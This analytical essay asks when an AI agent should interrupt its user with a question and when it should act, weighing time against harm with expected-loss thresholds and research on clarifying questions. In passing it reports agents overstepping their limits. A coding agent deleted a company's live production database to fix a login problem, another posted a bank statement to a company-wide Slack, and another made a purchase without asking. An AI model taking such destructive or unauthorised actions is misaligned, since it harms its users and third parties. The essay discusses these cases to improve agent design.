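Regulators have to decide how much a safety rule may cost for each death it prevents. They use the value of a statistical life, which adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, they would pay $14.2 million in total and, on average, prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's current official figure is $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

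The official figure of $14.2 million per life works out at $14.20 for each one-in-a-million risk of death. At $1 a minute, that equals about 14 minutes of the user's time. If the highest risk of death a user would accept to avoid a one-minute question is one in a million, they are valuing their own life at $1 million, about a fourteenth of the official figure.

Suppose an agent is ordering lunch for a meeting and finds "no nuts" next to a guest's name. It can't tell whether the guest dislikes nuts or has an allergy. If ordering the wrong dish has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the guest, the expected loss from death alone is $14.20, so the agent should ask. If asking takes $1 worth of the user's time, it is worthwhile whenever the risk of death is above about one in 14 million. Counting serious but survivable reactions would lower that threshold.

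The department's page *Economic values used in analysis* lists standard dollar values for both time and death, so its analysts regularly make a comparison that some critics consider impossible. American states that raised their speed limits in 1987 saved drivers about 125,000 hours per additional death. At the department's current value for a death, that trade would be worthwhile if an hour of a driver's time were worth more than about $114.

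The official figure is an average for small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone should accept certain death for $14.2 million. It also reflects choices made by the people who set it. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) put the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and the rise since then comes from adjusting for prices and incomes under the same method. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the figure for children. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. Both sides seem to accept that a regulator needs a figure, but they disagree about how to set it.

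Privacy loss is harder to quantify than death, partly because its severity varies so much between people. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) reports that an entrepreneur's agent confused the names of two chats and posted a bank statement to the whole company's Slack. Deleting the message takes seconds, but colleagues will still remember what they read. Another user wanted help choosing a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned, and the agent bought one without asking. She could presumably return that one too, so the harm was mostly extra work. The entrepreneur's loss might be trivial to someone with nothing to hide and very serious to someone whose spending reveals an illness. A standard gamble could give a figure for either person, but an average across people wouldn't describe both.

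### Why a severity score can't replace a price

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on harm may score it instead. In 2026, Anthropic had a model apply the company's 0–10 harm scale to coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live service's database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

It would be easy to multiply such a score by a probability and ask the user whenever the result passed some limit. The result would be meaningless, because the scale is only ordinal: a 10 is worse than a 7, but nothing in the definitions makes it 10/7 as bad. Squaring every score would keep all the harms in the same order and be just as faithful to the definitions, yet it can reverse a comparison between two risky actions:

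| Action | Chance × score | Chance × squared score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of deleting database rows (score 7) | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 5% chance of leaking all source code (score 10) | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The first action looks worse with the original scores, but squaring the scores makes the second look worse. Since the scale gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers, an agent can't use it to decide which action is more worth asking about.

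A harm score of zero also causes problems. Overwriting a scratch file can force the user to redo several minutes of work, but if the scale scores that harm as zero, an agent that multiplies harm by probability will always get zero and never ask about it. The scale is reasonable for finding serious harm, but it is a bad way to decide whether a small error is worth a question.

When Anthropic compared its automatic checks with manual approval, it counted the share of sessions that reached a given level or higher, which requires only the order of the scores. A designer who wants to multiply scores by probabilities also needs to know how far apart the levels are, and can use the standard gamble to find out. If deleting the rows for certain seems exactly as bad as a 1% chance of leaking the source code, the leak is 100 times as bad as the deletion. On that valuation, the second action in the table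 has an expected loss 50 times that of the first. This sets an exchange rate between the two harms, and the designer needs only one more comparison, between either harm and lost time, to express both in minutes.

### The case against a common scale

Critics of this approach hold that some values are incommensurable, so there is no true exchange rate for a designer to find. The best-known argument for this is the small-improvement argument, which appears in the work of the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. For example, the owner of the file agent's firm might compare losing 50 hours of staff time to needless questions with making one client's bank statement visible to the whole office. After careful thought, the owner can't say that either is worse.

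Neither outcome is worse than the other, but they aren't equally bad either. If they were, adding ten minutes to the 50 hours would make that outcome worse than the exposed statement, and the owner still can't say that it is. Adding or subtracting another few minutes doesn't help. If this argument is right, no exact number of hours equals the exposure, and any number that a designer writes down is invented. Chang concludes that such options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par".

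A common reply is that the owner doesn't know which outcome is worse. People may be unable to tell which of two suitcases is heavier, even after a sock is added to one, although each suitcase has an exact weight. The analogy isn't decisive, because a scale would settle the question about the suitcases and it is hard to say what would settle the owner's. John Broome has defended another reply, that "worse than" is vague in the way "bald" is. A man with no hair is certainly bald, but there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, there may be a range of hours within which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that the lost time is worse.

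A range is often enough to decide whether the agent should ask, so a designer doesn't have to resolve this dispute. Suppose the owner is sure that the exposed statement is worse than losing 10 hours but not as bad as losing 1,000. At $1 a minute, that puts the harm between $600 and $60,000. The table shows whether a $1 question is worth asking at three levels of risk.

| Chance of exposing the statement | Expected loss | Decision |
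|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6 to $600 | Ask |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 cents to $60 | Undetermined |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 cents to 60 cents | Act |

The range leaves the decision open only when the chance is between one in 600 and one in 60,000. That is still a wide band, and within it the designer has to decide on other grounds, such as a preference for caution. But outside it, the objection that lost time and harm can't be measured on the same scale doesn't affect the decision.

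Leaving the band open has its own risk. Suppose a designer starts with a rule whose questions take 50 hours of staff time a year, then switches to one that saves those hours but exposes one bank statement a year. Neither rule seems worse, so there is no objection to the change. A year later, the designer switches to a rule that prevents the exposure but takes 50 hours and ten minutes. Again neither seems worse, but the firm now has a rule that is ten minutes a year worse than the original. Economists use examples like this to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all options. A designer could also avoid the loss without deciding how many hours an exposure is worth, by remembering the earlier rule and refusing any change that leads to a rule worse than it.

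A refusal to state a price doesn't prove that none exists, though people often treat it as proof. A parent asked how much money would make up for a child's broken arm will probably be offended. Raz argues that some refusals like this are part of the relationship itself, because someone who would consider selling a friendship doesn't really have one. Yet the same parent lets the child ride a bicycle, and buys a good helmet but not the most expensive one. These choices may follow a fairly stable exchange rate that the parent would never say aloud. If so, a designer can learn the rate from the choices.

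If someone really has no exchange rate between time and safety, their choices won't settle around one, even after they have thought carefully and know the odds, and modest changes in the stakes won't tip their decisions. A rate inferred from a few of those choices would only reflect the cases they happened to face. A handful of decisions makes it hard to tell this person from someone who does have a rate, so the designer has reason to look at many choices, record a range, and be suspicious if that range is implausibly narrow.

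The case against a common scale is therefore a strong reason to avoid false precision. It is a weaker reason to abandon prices, since a designer who rejects them still has to write a rule for when the agent asks and when it acts. The objection is strongest for harms that somebody thinks no saving of time could justify. Even a wide range of prices can't represent that view, because the upper end would be infinite.

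### When the user saves the time and others bear the harm

The discussion so far has assumed that lost time and harm fall on the same person. Often they don't. When an agent acts without asking, the user saves the minute that a question would have taken, but a mistake may harm a stranger. This objection would remain even if every harm had an exact value.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and, to fix it, deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that people arrived to collect cars on a Saturday morning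 and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while the firms did emergency work of their own. He expected the billing errors to take weeks to clear up.

The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, so the permanent damage was much smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his account. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours. The recovery didn't make up for the Saturday the rental firms lost or the time people spent waiting at the counter, whereas a quick question to Crane would not have inconvenienced any of them.

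A standard gamble goes wrong in a case like this because it measures how much the person answering minds the harm. If Crane said what risk of disruption he would accept to avoid a question, his answer would show how much he minds the disruption to PocketOS, including any concern he has for his customers, but not how bad it would be for a traveller without a car. The value of a statistical life is similar, since it is based on what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves. To include harm to others, a designer needs to value it from the point of view of the people who would suffer it.

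Pricing a harm correctly doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable to impose it. If the user saves $1 and a stranger faces an expected loss of 20 cents, the net gain is 80 cents, but the stranger bears the risk and gets nothing in return. People accept many small risks from others on the grounds that everyone benefits from the practice. For example, drivers put pedestrians in some danger, but most pedestrians also drive or eat food delivered by road. Similarly, clients of the file agent's firm might pay lower fees because its staff answer fewer questions. This justification is weaker when the same people repeatedly bear the risk while others get the benefit, or when those at risk don't know that an agent is handling their records.

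Having to compensate victims would give users a reason to take the damage seriously, but nobody can rely on compensation yet. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections murky even for a purchase that goes wrong, where the loss is a sum of money and the victim is the agent's own user. A stranger whose bank statement was leaked is unlikely to find compensation easier to get.

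A designer can keep the single-threshold rule and give extra weight to harm that falls on others. With no extra weight, the file agent deletes the folder of apparent duplicates without asking because the expected loss is only 20 cents. If harm to clients counts three times as much, the weighted loss is 60 cents and the agent still deletes the folder, but if it counts ten times as much, the loss is $2 and the agent asks. Designers can't work out the right weight by arithmetic. Someone who believes that clients are entitled not to have their records put at risk for a clerk's convenience will probably reject any finite weight, since enough saved minutes could still outweigh the clients' loss.

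Asking the user is an imperfect way to protect other people. A clerk who approves a deletion that could harm clients may know nothing about those clients and bear none of their loss, and has no authority to accept the risk for them. Sometimes the agent can ask the affected person directly, as when a colleague who owns an old code branch marked for deletion is on the same chat system. The question takes the colleague's time, but the colleague may prefer a minute's interruption to losing a week of code.

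## Setting one threshold by expected loss

Suppose a user's answer to one question would reveal exactly what the user wants. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user pays c and the mistake doesn't happen. This is why the single-threshold rule tells the agent to ask when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

The threshold is c/L. When the probability of a misreading is above it, asking has a lower expected loss than acting. The threshold depends only on how the burden of a question compares with the harm of a mistake, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

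If a question costs $1, the file agent's threshold is 1/5, or 20%, for a misfiled report, 1/30, or 3.3%, for two contracts merged into one, and 1/200,000 for permanently deleted client records. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it should file the report but ask about the contracts.

The threshold rises in proportion to the cost of asking. The last two columns of the table use the costs worked out earlier for a user doing light work (17.5 cents) and a user fixing a bug ($5.15).

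| Mistake | Loss | $1 question | Light work | Fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled report | $5 | 20% | 3.5% | Never ask |
| Merged contracts | $30 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 17% |
| Deleted client records | $200,000 | 5 in a million | 0.9 in a million | 26 in a million |

A common alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. That level is right only for mistakes that cost ten times as much as a question. If a question costs $1, the agent will ask too often when a mistake would cost $5 and too rarely when it would cost $30.

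A user who sometimes approves without reading gets less from each question, which raises the threshold.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When an agent offers help nobody has requested, it can do nothing instead of asking or acting. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out thresholds for this case while building LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

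The calculation starts from four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. The designer gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If g is the probability that the user wants the action (so g = 1 − p), then

expected utility of acting = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of doing nothing = g × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(nothing, unwanted)

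Let B be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and let K be the harm of an unwanted one, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). If g is the probability that the action is wanted, acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility when g = K/(K + B), and acting is better when g is higher.

Asking adds two more outcomes. It is usually better than acting if the user doesn't want the action, and slightly worse if the user does. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

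Suppose the file agent notices two contracts that look like duplicates. Merging them saves the user $3 if the user wants it and costs $30 if not, and a question costs $1. The expected values in dollars are

merge: 3g − 30(1 − g)

ask: 3g − 1

do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when g is above 33%, and merging is better than asking when g is above 96.7%. The upper threshold corresponds to the earlier 3.3% misreading probability, while the lower one is new. An agent that thinks there is a 20% chance the user wants the merger is very unsure, but it should leave the contracts alone without asking, because the answer will probably be no and asking can save at most $3.

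For the user fixing a bug, the loss from asking a question is greater than the most the merger could save, so the agent should never ask. It should merge if g is above 91% and otherwise do nothing. The table's 17% threshold for this user and merged contracts was calculated on the assumption that the user had ordered the job and doing nothing wasn't an option.

Horvitz points out that the utilities change with the situation. Unwanted help is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act at a lower probability. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

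*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), extends the method to any number of actions. Each action's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against g, and the agent picks the action whose line is highest at the current g. It never picks an action whose line is never highest, such as asking in the case of the user fixing a bug. The survey also warns that a fixed probability threshold isn't generally optimal if the available actions vary in quality or risk. An agent that is 95% sure its user wants help should still hold back if the only help it can give is poor.

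### What an answer is worth

The product pL gives the value of a question only when the agent has one action in mind and the answer settles everything. The general quantity is the value of information, which compares the best the agent can do now with the best it can expect to do once it has the answer:

value of information = (expected loss of the best action now) − (expected loss of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers)

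The agent should ask if the result exceeds c.

Suppose a user tells the file agent to "clear out the old price lists". The agent estimates a 70% chance that the user wants the lists deleted and a 30% chance that the user wants them archived. If it deletes lists that the user wanted archived, rebuilding them costs $30. If it archives lists that the user wanted deleted, deleting them later costs $5.

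| Action | If the user wants them deleted (70%) | If the user wants them archived (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | $0 | $30 | $9.00 |
| Archive | $5 | $0 | $3.50 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should archive the lists, even though the user probably wants them deleted. Archiving has an expected loss of $3.50. Asking "Delete them or archive them?" would eliminate that loss, so the answer is worth $3.50. The agent should ask a user for whom the interruption costs $1, but not one who is fixing a bug, for whom it costs more than $3.50. If the agent had considered only the more likely reading, it would have valued the answer at 0.3 × $30 = $9 and interrupted both users.

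A question can also be informative without lowering the expected loss. Suppose the agent asks instead whether the prices have expired. It expects a yes with probability 75%, which would raise the chance that the user wants deletion to 80%, and a no with probability 25%, which would lower it to 40%. After a yes, archiving has an expected loss of $4 and deleting $6. After a no, archiving has an expected loss of $2 and deleting $18. The agent archives either way, so its average expected loss stays at 0.75 × $4 + 0.25 × $2 = $3.50. An agent that asked questions to reduce its uncertainty would still consider this one somewhat useful.

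If we don't count the attention it takes from the user, an answer can't have negative expected value, because the agent is free to ignore it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and chooses from the same actions before and after the answer, though real agents don't meet either condition perfectly.

Leading models are not good at telling which facts would change a decision. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), Tang, Fan and colleagues gave four of them 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or staffing shifts, in which an operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Optimization software calculated how much each fact mattered. In one task, the agent had to choose a candy recipe. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowered the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe the same, so there was no reason to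 ask about it. Correcting the price of maltose changed the recipe. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that would not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

The value of an answer also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, learning that one vehicle had to return early could prevent a loss of up to 35% for an agent that had only the records, but less than 1% for an agent that knew all the other hidden facts. Learning about a 25-minute limit on each ride would prevent no loss for the first agent, but a 14% loss for the second. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time would therefore see no reason to ask about the ride limit first, even though it eventually needs the answer.

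### Guessing animals and diagnosing patients

Dong and colleagues built an agent that applies the formula one question at a time. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean, drafts a few questions, and predicts how the user would answer each question under each possible meaning. The agent calculates the value of each question, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. It repeats this until no question has a positive result.

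The researchers compared this agent with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a fixed level of confidence, trying several settings for each. It did at least as well as the best of them in 18 of 20 comparisons, which also covered flight booking and online shopping. The table shows how one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored on a mixture of animal games and medical diagnoses as the penalty for each question rose. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The published scores are consistent with totals for ten games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20.

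| Price of a question | Best competing method | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The new method's largest gain, 1.36 points, came with a penalty of 0.05 per question. At 0.10, an agent that asked until it was 50% confident did better than the new method, and at 0.20 the best policy was to ask nothing. The comparison is somewhat hard on the new method because the researchers picked the best competitor separately for each penalty, which a designer can't do in advance. But given its negative score at 0.20, the agent was probably overestimating what its questions would achieve. An agent that valued answers correctly would on average do no worse than one that never asks, since it could always decline to ask.

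One possible reason is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses. This made the calculation less reliable for diagnoses, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

The stakes influenced behaviour as intended. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the Gemini agent cut its questions from 8.5 to 4.2 per animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 per diagnosis. An agent using GPT-4.1 barely changed in either task. In one example from the animal game, the agent using value of information guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, while an agent that waited for 90% confidence needed 17. In one diagnosis, the agent with the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, while the agent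 using value of information asked 13 and got it right.

The agent's caution in diagnosis follows from the 1 and the 10, which Dong and colleagues chose rather than measured. If a diagnosis were worth 100 points, the same agent would accept a penalty ten times as large for each question. The scoring also treats all wrong diagnoses alike, so an agent lost as many points for mistaking constipation for appendicitis as for mistaking appendicitis for constipation. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can act sensibly on the point values it is given, at least when the penalty for asking is small, but it can't justify any particular penalty for a misdiagnosis.

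### When the user can correct a mistake

The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, called REVOIR, works with open-ended requests. One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. The agent decides what to do in five steps:

1. It proposes five readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
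2. It drafts up to five questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each reading.
4. It drafts the response it would then give, estimates how good that would be, and averages over the readings.
5. It subtracts the cost of the words the user would have to read and write, and asks the best question only if the result beats responding immediately.

On a set of ambiguous questions, a small language model scored 0.495 out of 1 for correctness when it answered directly, and 0.619 when the researchers showed it the right answer and let it rephrase. REVOIR scored 0.553 with the most generous word budgets, about halfway between the two. With the same budgets, a version that tried to reduce uncertainty instead of improving the response scored 0.536 and asked 9.1 questions, compared with REVOIR's 5.6. One would expect this if many of its questions were like the one about expired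 prices. An ordinary agent that took a vote among 20 attempts scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564. It asked about as many questions but used more than three times as much computation.

The second test involved cooking and household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An agent trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. The researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so REVOIR asked fewer questions mostly because it skipped those that wouldn't have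 helped.

In a variant of the first test, the user could reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant. At the most generous budgets, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6, and users made 1.3 corrections, so they clarified what they meant 3.9 times in total. Correctness rose slightly, to 0.562. At the tightest budgets, questions also fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections raised the total number of clarifications to 2.2. The other methods mostly asked as much as before or more.

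REVOIR asks less here because a correction supplies the same information as an answer, and the user has to give it only if the agent was wrong. Suppose answering a question and correcting a mistake each cost $1, and the agent has a 40% chance of misreading the request. Asking always costs $1, while acting first costs 40 cents on average. If a correction is no more expensive than an answer, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is. L has fallen to c, so the threshold c/L is 100%.

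This works only if the user notices the mistake and the first attempt does no lasting damage. Both are reasonable to assume for a question about a film. The file agent could use the same effect by listing the documents it has renamed next to an undo button, which would make many of its questions unnecessary. If the agent has permanently deleted a folder, a later correction does not reduce L.

Some questions are also unnecessary because an agent can cover several readings in one answer. A different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to do this with ambiguous questions, for instance by naming the actor in each version of the film. When the model was allowed some reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. This approach doesn't work when the readings call for incompatible actions, such as deleting a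 folder and keeping it.

All these tests used simulated users. People who read 89 of the conversations agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the final answer was satisfactory. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a fact, like the limit on ride length, that is useful only in combination with others.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A designer could skip these calculations, state the losses in the agent's instructions, and let the model weigh them. So far this seems to work badly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, acting as an ordinary reasoning agent, asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whichever reading of the request it had picked.

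Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether models respond to the size of the penalty for asking a question. A simulated robot had dropped an object or failed to find one, and a model had to either diagnose the cause and start a repair or ask a person first. A wrong repair added a penalty of 10 and a question added 3, on a scale where one retry counted as 1. If the person's answers were always right, the model should have asked whenever its chance of a wrong diagnosis exceeded 3/10, or 30%. The simulated person gave a useful answer only 80% of the time, which raised the threshold to 41%. Reducing the penalty for a question to 1 lowered the threshold to 18%, and increasing it to 6 raised the threshold to 76%. At a penalty of 10, asking was never worthwhile.

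When the six models had to say from camera images why an object was dropped, they were wrong about two thirds of the time. They should therefore have asked when the penalty for asking was 1 or 3 and gone ahead when it was 6 or 10. Three asked every time, whatever the penalty. A fourth model asked in 19% to 29% of cases at every penalty level. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and the best current models may respond better.

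Giving a model the rule doesn't help if its estimate of p is wrong. One model, told to ask whenever its chance of being right fell below the threshold, reported 100% confidence every time and asked in only 11% of cases. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often the model is right on a sample of past cases and using that figure instead. For the file agent, a designer might find that four of its last 100 proposed mergers were wrong. This 4% estimate is rough but just above the 3.3% threshold, so the agent should ask before merging contracts unless it has another way to tell good mergers from bad ones.

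The agent may be able to find the answer itself. When the penalty for asking a person was 6 or more, the best choice for four of the six models was to read the robot's own force sensors, which carried a penalty of 0.5. The file agent could similarly open both contracts and compare the signatures.

### How people decide

People often make this choice without doing any arithmetic. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments testing whether people's choices still follow expected loss.

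In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four drinks or eight, and the customer's preference was either almost certain or completely open. With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure of the preference. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list every drink.

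The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than what someone with full information would do. It equals the value of a perfectly informative answer. They fitted a model in which a perfectly suited reply is worth 1 and listing everything carries a penalty of 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one. From their estimates, the expected regret for a long list is 0.32 when the preference is open and 0.17 when it is nearly certain. For a short list it is 0.11 in both cases, because reciting all four drinks is safe and carries only a small penalty. In the fitted model, people ask half the time when expected regret is 0.18. Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the penalty for a long answer predicted people's choices less well.

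The second experiment tested physical actions with 120 people. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and the kitchen has one, two or three closed cabinets. In others, a mistake is more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act. Going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and going from two to three left it unchanged. This is consistent with a threshold, because with two cabinets the chance of picking the wrong one is already 50%, which is probably well above c/L when the friend is in the room.

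The effect of severity fits the single-threshold rule less well. Opening the wrong cabinet wastes a second or two, hardly more than asking does, so an agent following the rule would often just open one, but it would certainly ask about the door. Participants distinguished the two cases much less sharply, with more serious mistakes raising the rating for asking by only about 4 points. They may ask partly out of politeness, or they may not have taken the hypothetical sledgehammer very seriously.

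Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the first experiment, where the losses are all forms of effort in speaking or listening. They see no obvious common scale for the time a long answer wastes and the damage from breaking down a door. The evidence that people weigh expected loss is therefore strongest where the losses were easy to compare. This evidence also describes what people do, and they might do better with a different rule.

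### How much an error in the price matters

A designer's estimate of L may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The threshold then moves by the same factor in the opposite direction, but the agent's decision often stays the same. The table shows what the file agent does about a merger when a question costs $1 and the designer estimates the loss at $3, $30 or $300.

| Designer's figure for L | Threshold | 10% chance of misreading | 2% chance | 0.1% chance |
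|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 33% | Act | Act | Act |
| $30 | 3.3% | Ask | Act | Act |
| $300 | 0.33% | Ask | Ask | Act |

If the true loss is $30, an estimate ten times too high changes the decision only when the probability of a misreading is between 0.33% and 3.3%, and an estimate ten times too low changes it only between 3.3% and 33%. A rough estimate is therefore good enough when the agent is nearly certain or badly confused, because an error of ten times in either direction wouldn't change what it does.

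Underestimating the harm can lose more than overestimating it. If the figure is ten times too high, the agent asks some questions that aren't worth asking, and each wastes at most its $1 price. If the figure is ten times too low, the agent goes ahead in cases where the true expected loss is up to ten times the price of a question, so a single decision can be worse by as much as $9. For example, at a 20% chance of misreading, the agent merges the contracts at an expected loss of $6 to avoid a $1 question.

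This is a reason to choose a figure for L near the top of the plausible range, but a limited one, because needless questions can be far more common than harmful failures to ask. If the agent handles 1,000 mergers with a 1% chance of misreading and only ten with a 20% chance, the high figure wastes 70 cents on each of the 1,000, or $700. The low figure loses $5 on each of the ten, or $50. A designer with a log of the agent's past decisions can count how many fall into each group before choosing.

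An error in p has the same effect as an error in L, because the rule uses only their product. A designer can check p for mergers against a few hundred past cases. But the threshold for deleting client records is five in a million, so an agent would have to make hundreds of thousands of deletions before a designer could tell from the results whether p was above or below the threshold.

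## Handling errors that are severe, unlikely and irreversible

The single-threshold rule works best for errors that happen often enough to count. It is weakest for rare ones like the permanent deletion of client records, where a designer has to establish whether the chance of error is above or below five in a million.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the file agent has made n permanent deletions without destroying any client records. If each deletion independently carries a chance p of error, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

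(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut, called the rule of three, is accurate when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 60 operations without a disaster, the true rate could still be 5%.

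For the file agent, 3/n has to fall to five in a million, which requires 600,000 deletions without an error. A firm that made 100 permanent deletions every working day would need 24 years to reach that number.

An agent that is safe enough can also fail this test. If its true error rate is one in a million, a fifth of the threshold, it still has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600,000 deletions. After one error, the firm has lost the records, and the designer needs about 950,000 deletions in total to reach the same conclusion.

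An agent's clean record also means little if nobody looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A firm may not notice a missing file until the client asks for it two years later, so a lack of complaints about last month's deletions is weak evidence that they were safe. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the agent's earlier record may not apply to the new model at all.

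Using the upper limit as if it were an estimate of p can distort the decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits chosen for caution can backfire in decision calculations. The single-threshold rule needs the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how plausible each is, and the upper limit is near the top of the plausible range. After 300,000 clean deletions, the upper limit is ten in a million. Using it gives an expected loss of $2, so the agent would ask. If every value of p seemed equally plausible beforehand, the average after those deletions is 3.3 in a million. The expected loss is then 67 cents, and the agent should act.

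But the decision can depend on which neutral starting assumption is used. After 150,000 clean deletions, the same starting assumption as before gives an expected loss of $1.33, which means the agent should ask. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 67 cents, which means it should act. The paper's advice is to use whatever is already known about the process, such as how often the agent's file comparison misses a difference.

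### Building a small probability from larger ones

A designer can avoid waiting for a very rare event by breaking it into steps that are each common enough to measure. Suppose tests show that the comparison wrongly treats a folder as a duplicate once in 1,000 times, that one in 50 of those folders holds client records, and that the backup fails in one in 20 of those cases. The chance of permanent loss is then

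1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000

A few thousand tests could give a rough figure for each step. But each figure has to be the rate among cases that got through the previous steps, which is easy to get wrong. If the command that deletes a folder also deletes its backup, the last factor is 1 instead of 1/20. The chance of losing client records then rises to 20 in a million, and the expected loss to $4. This is a realistic worry because the agent that destroyed the course platform's database also removed the backups its owner could see.

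*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the same principle inside a language model. The paper estimates how often a model's top choice for the next word or word fragment is a particular one, when the true chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method sets a series of levels in the model's internal activity, each closer to the rare output. It then estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next and multiplies these chances together.

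The method was tested on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. When scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the strongest existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to guess too high. A designer protecting client records has a similar reason to prefer estimates that are too high, though they lead the agent to ask more questions. However, the method can't estimate p, the probability that the file agent misunderstands its user, because it measures how often a model produces a given word.

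### Asking the model for its own estimate

The easiest way to get p is to ask the agent, since a language model will give a probability whenever asked. Several recent tests have compared these estimates with actual outcomes.

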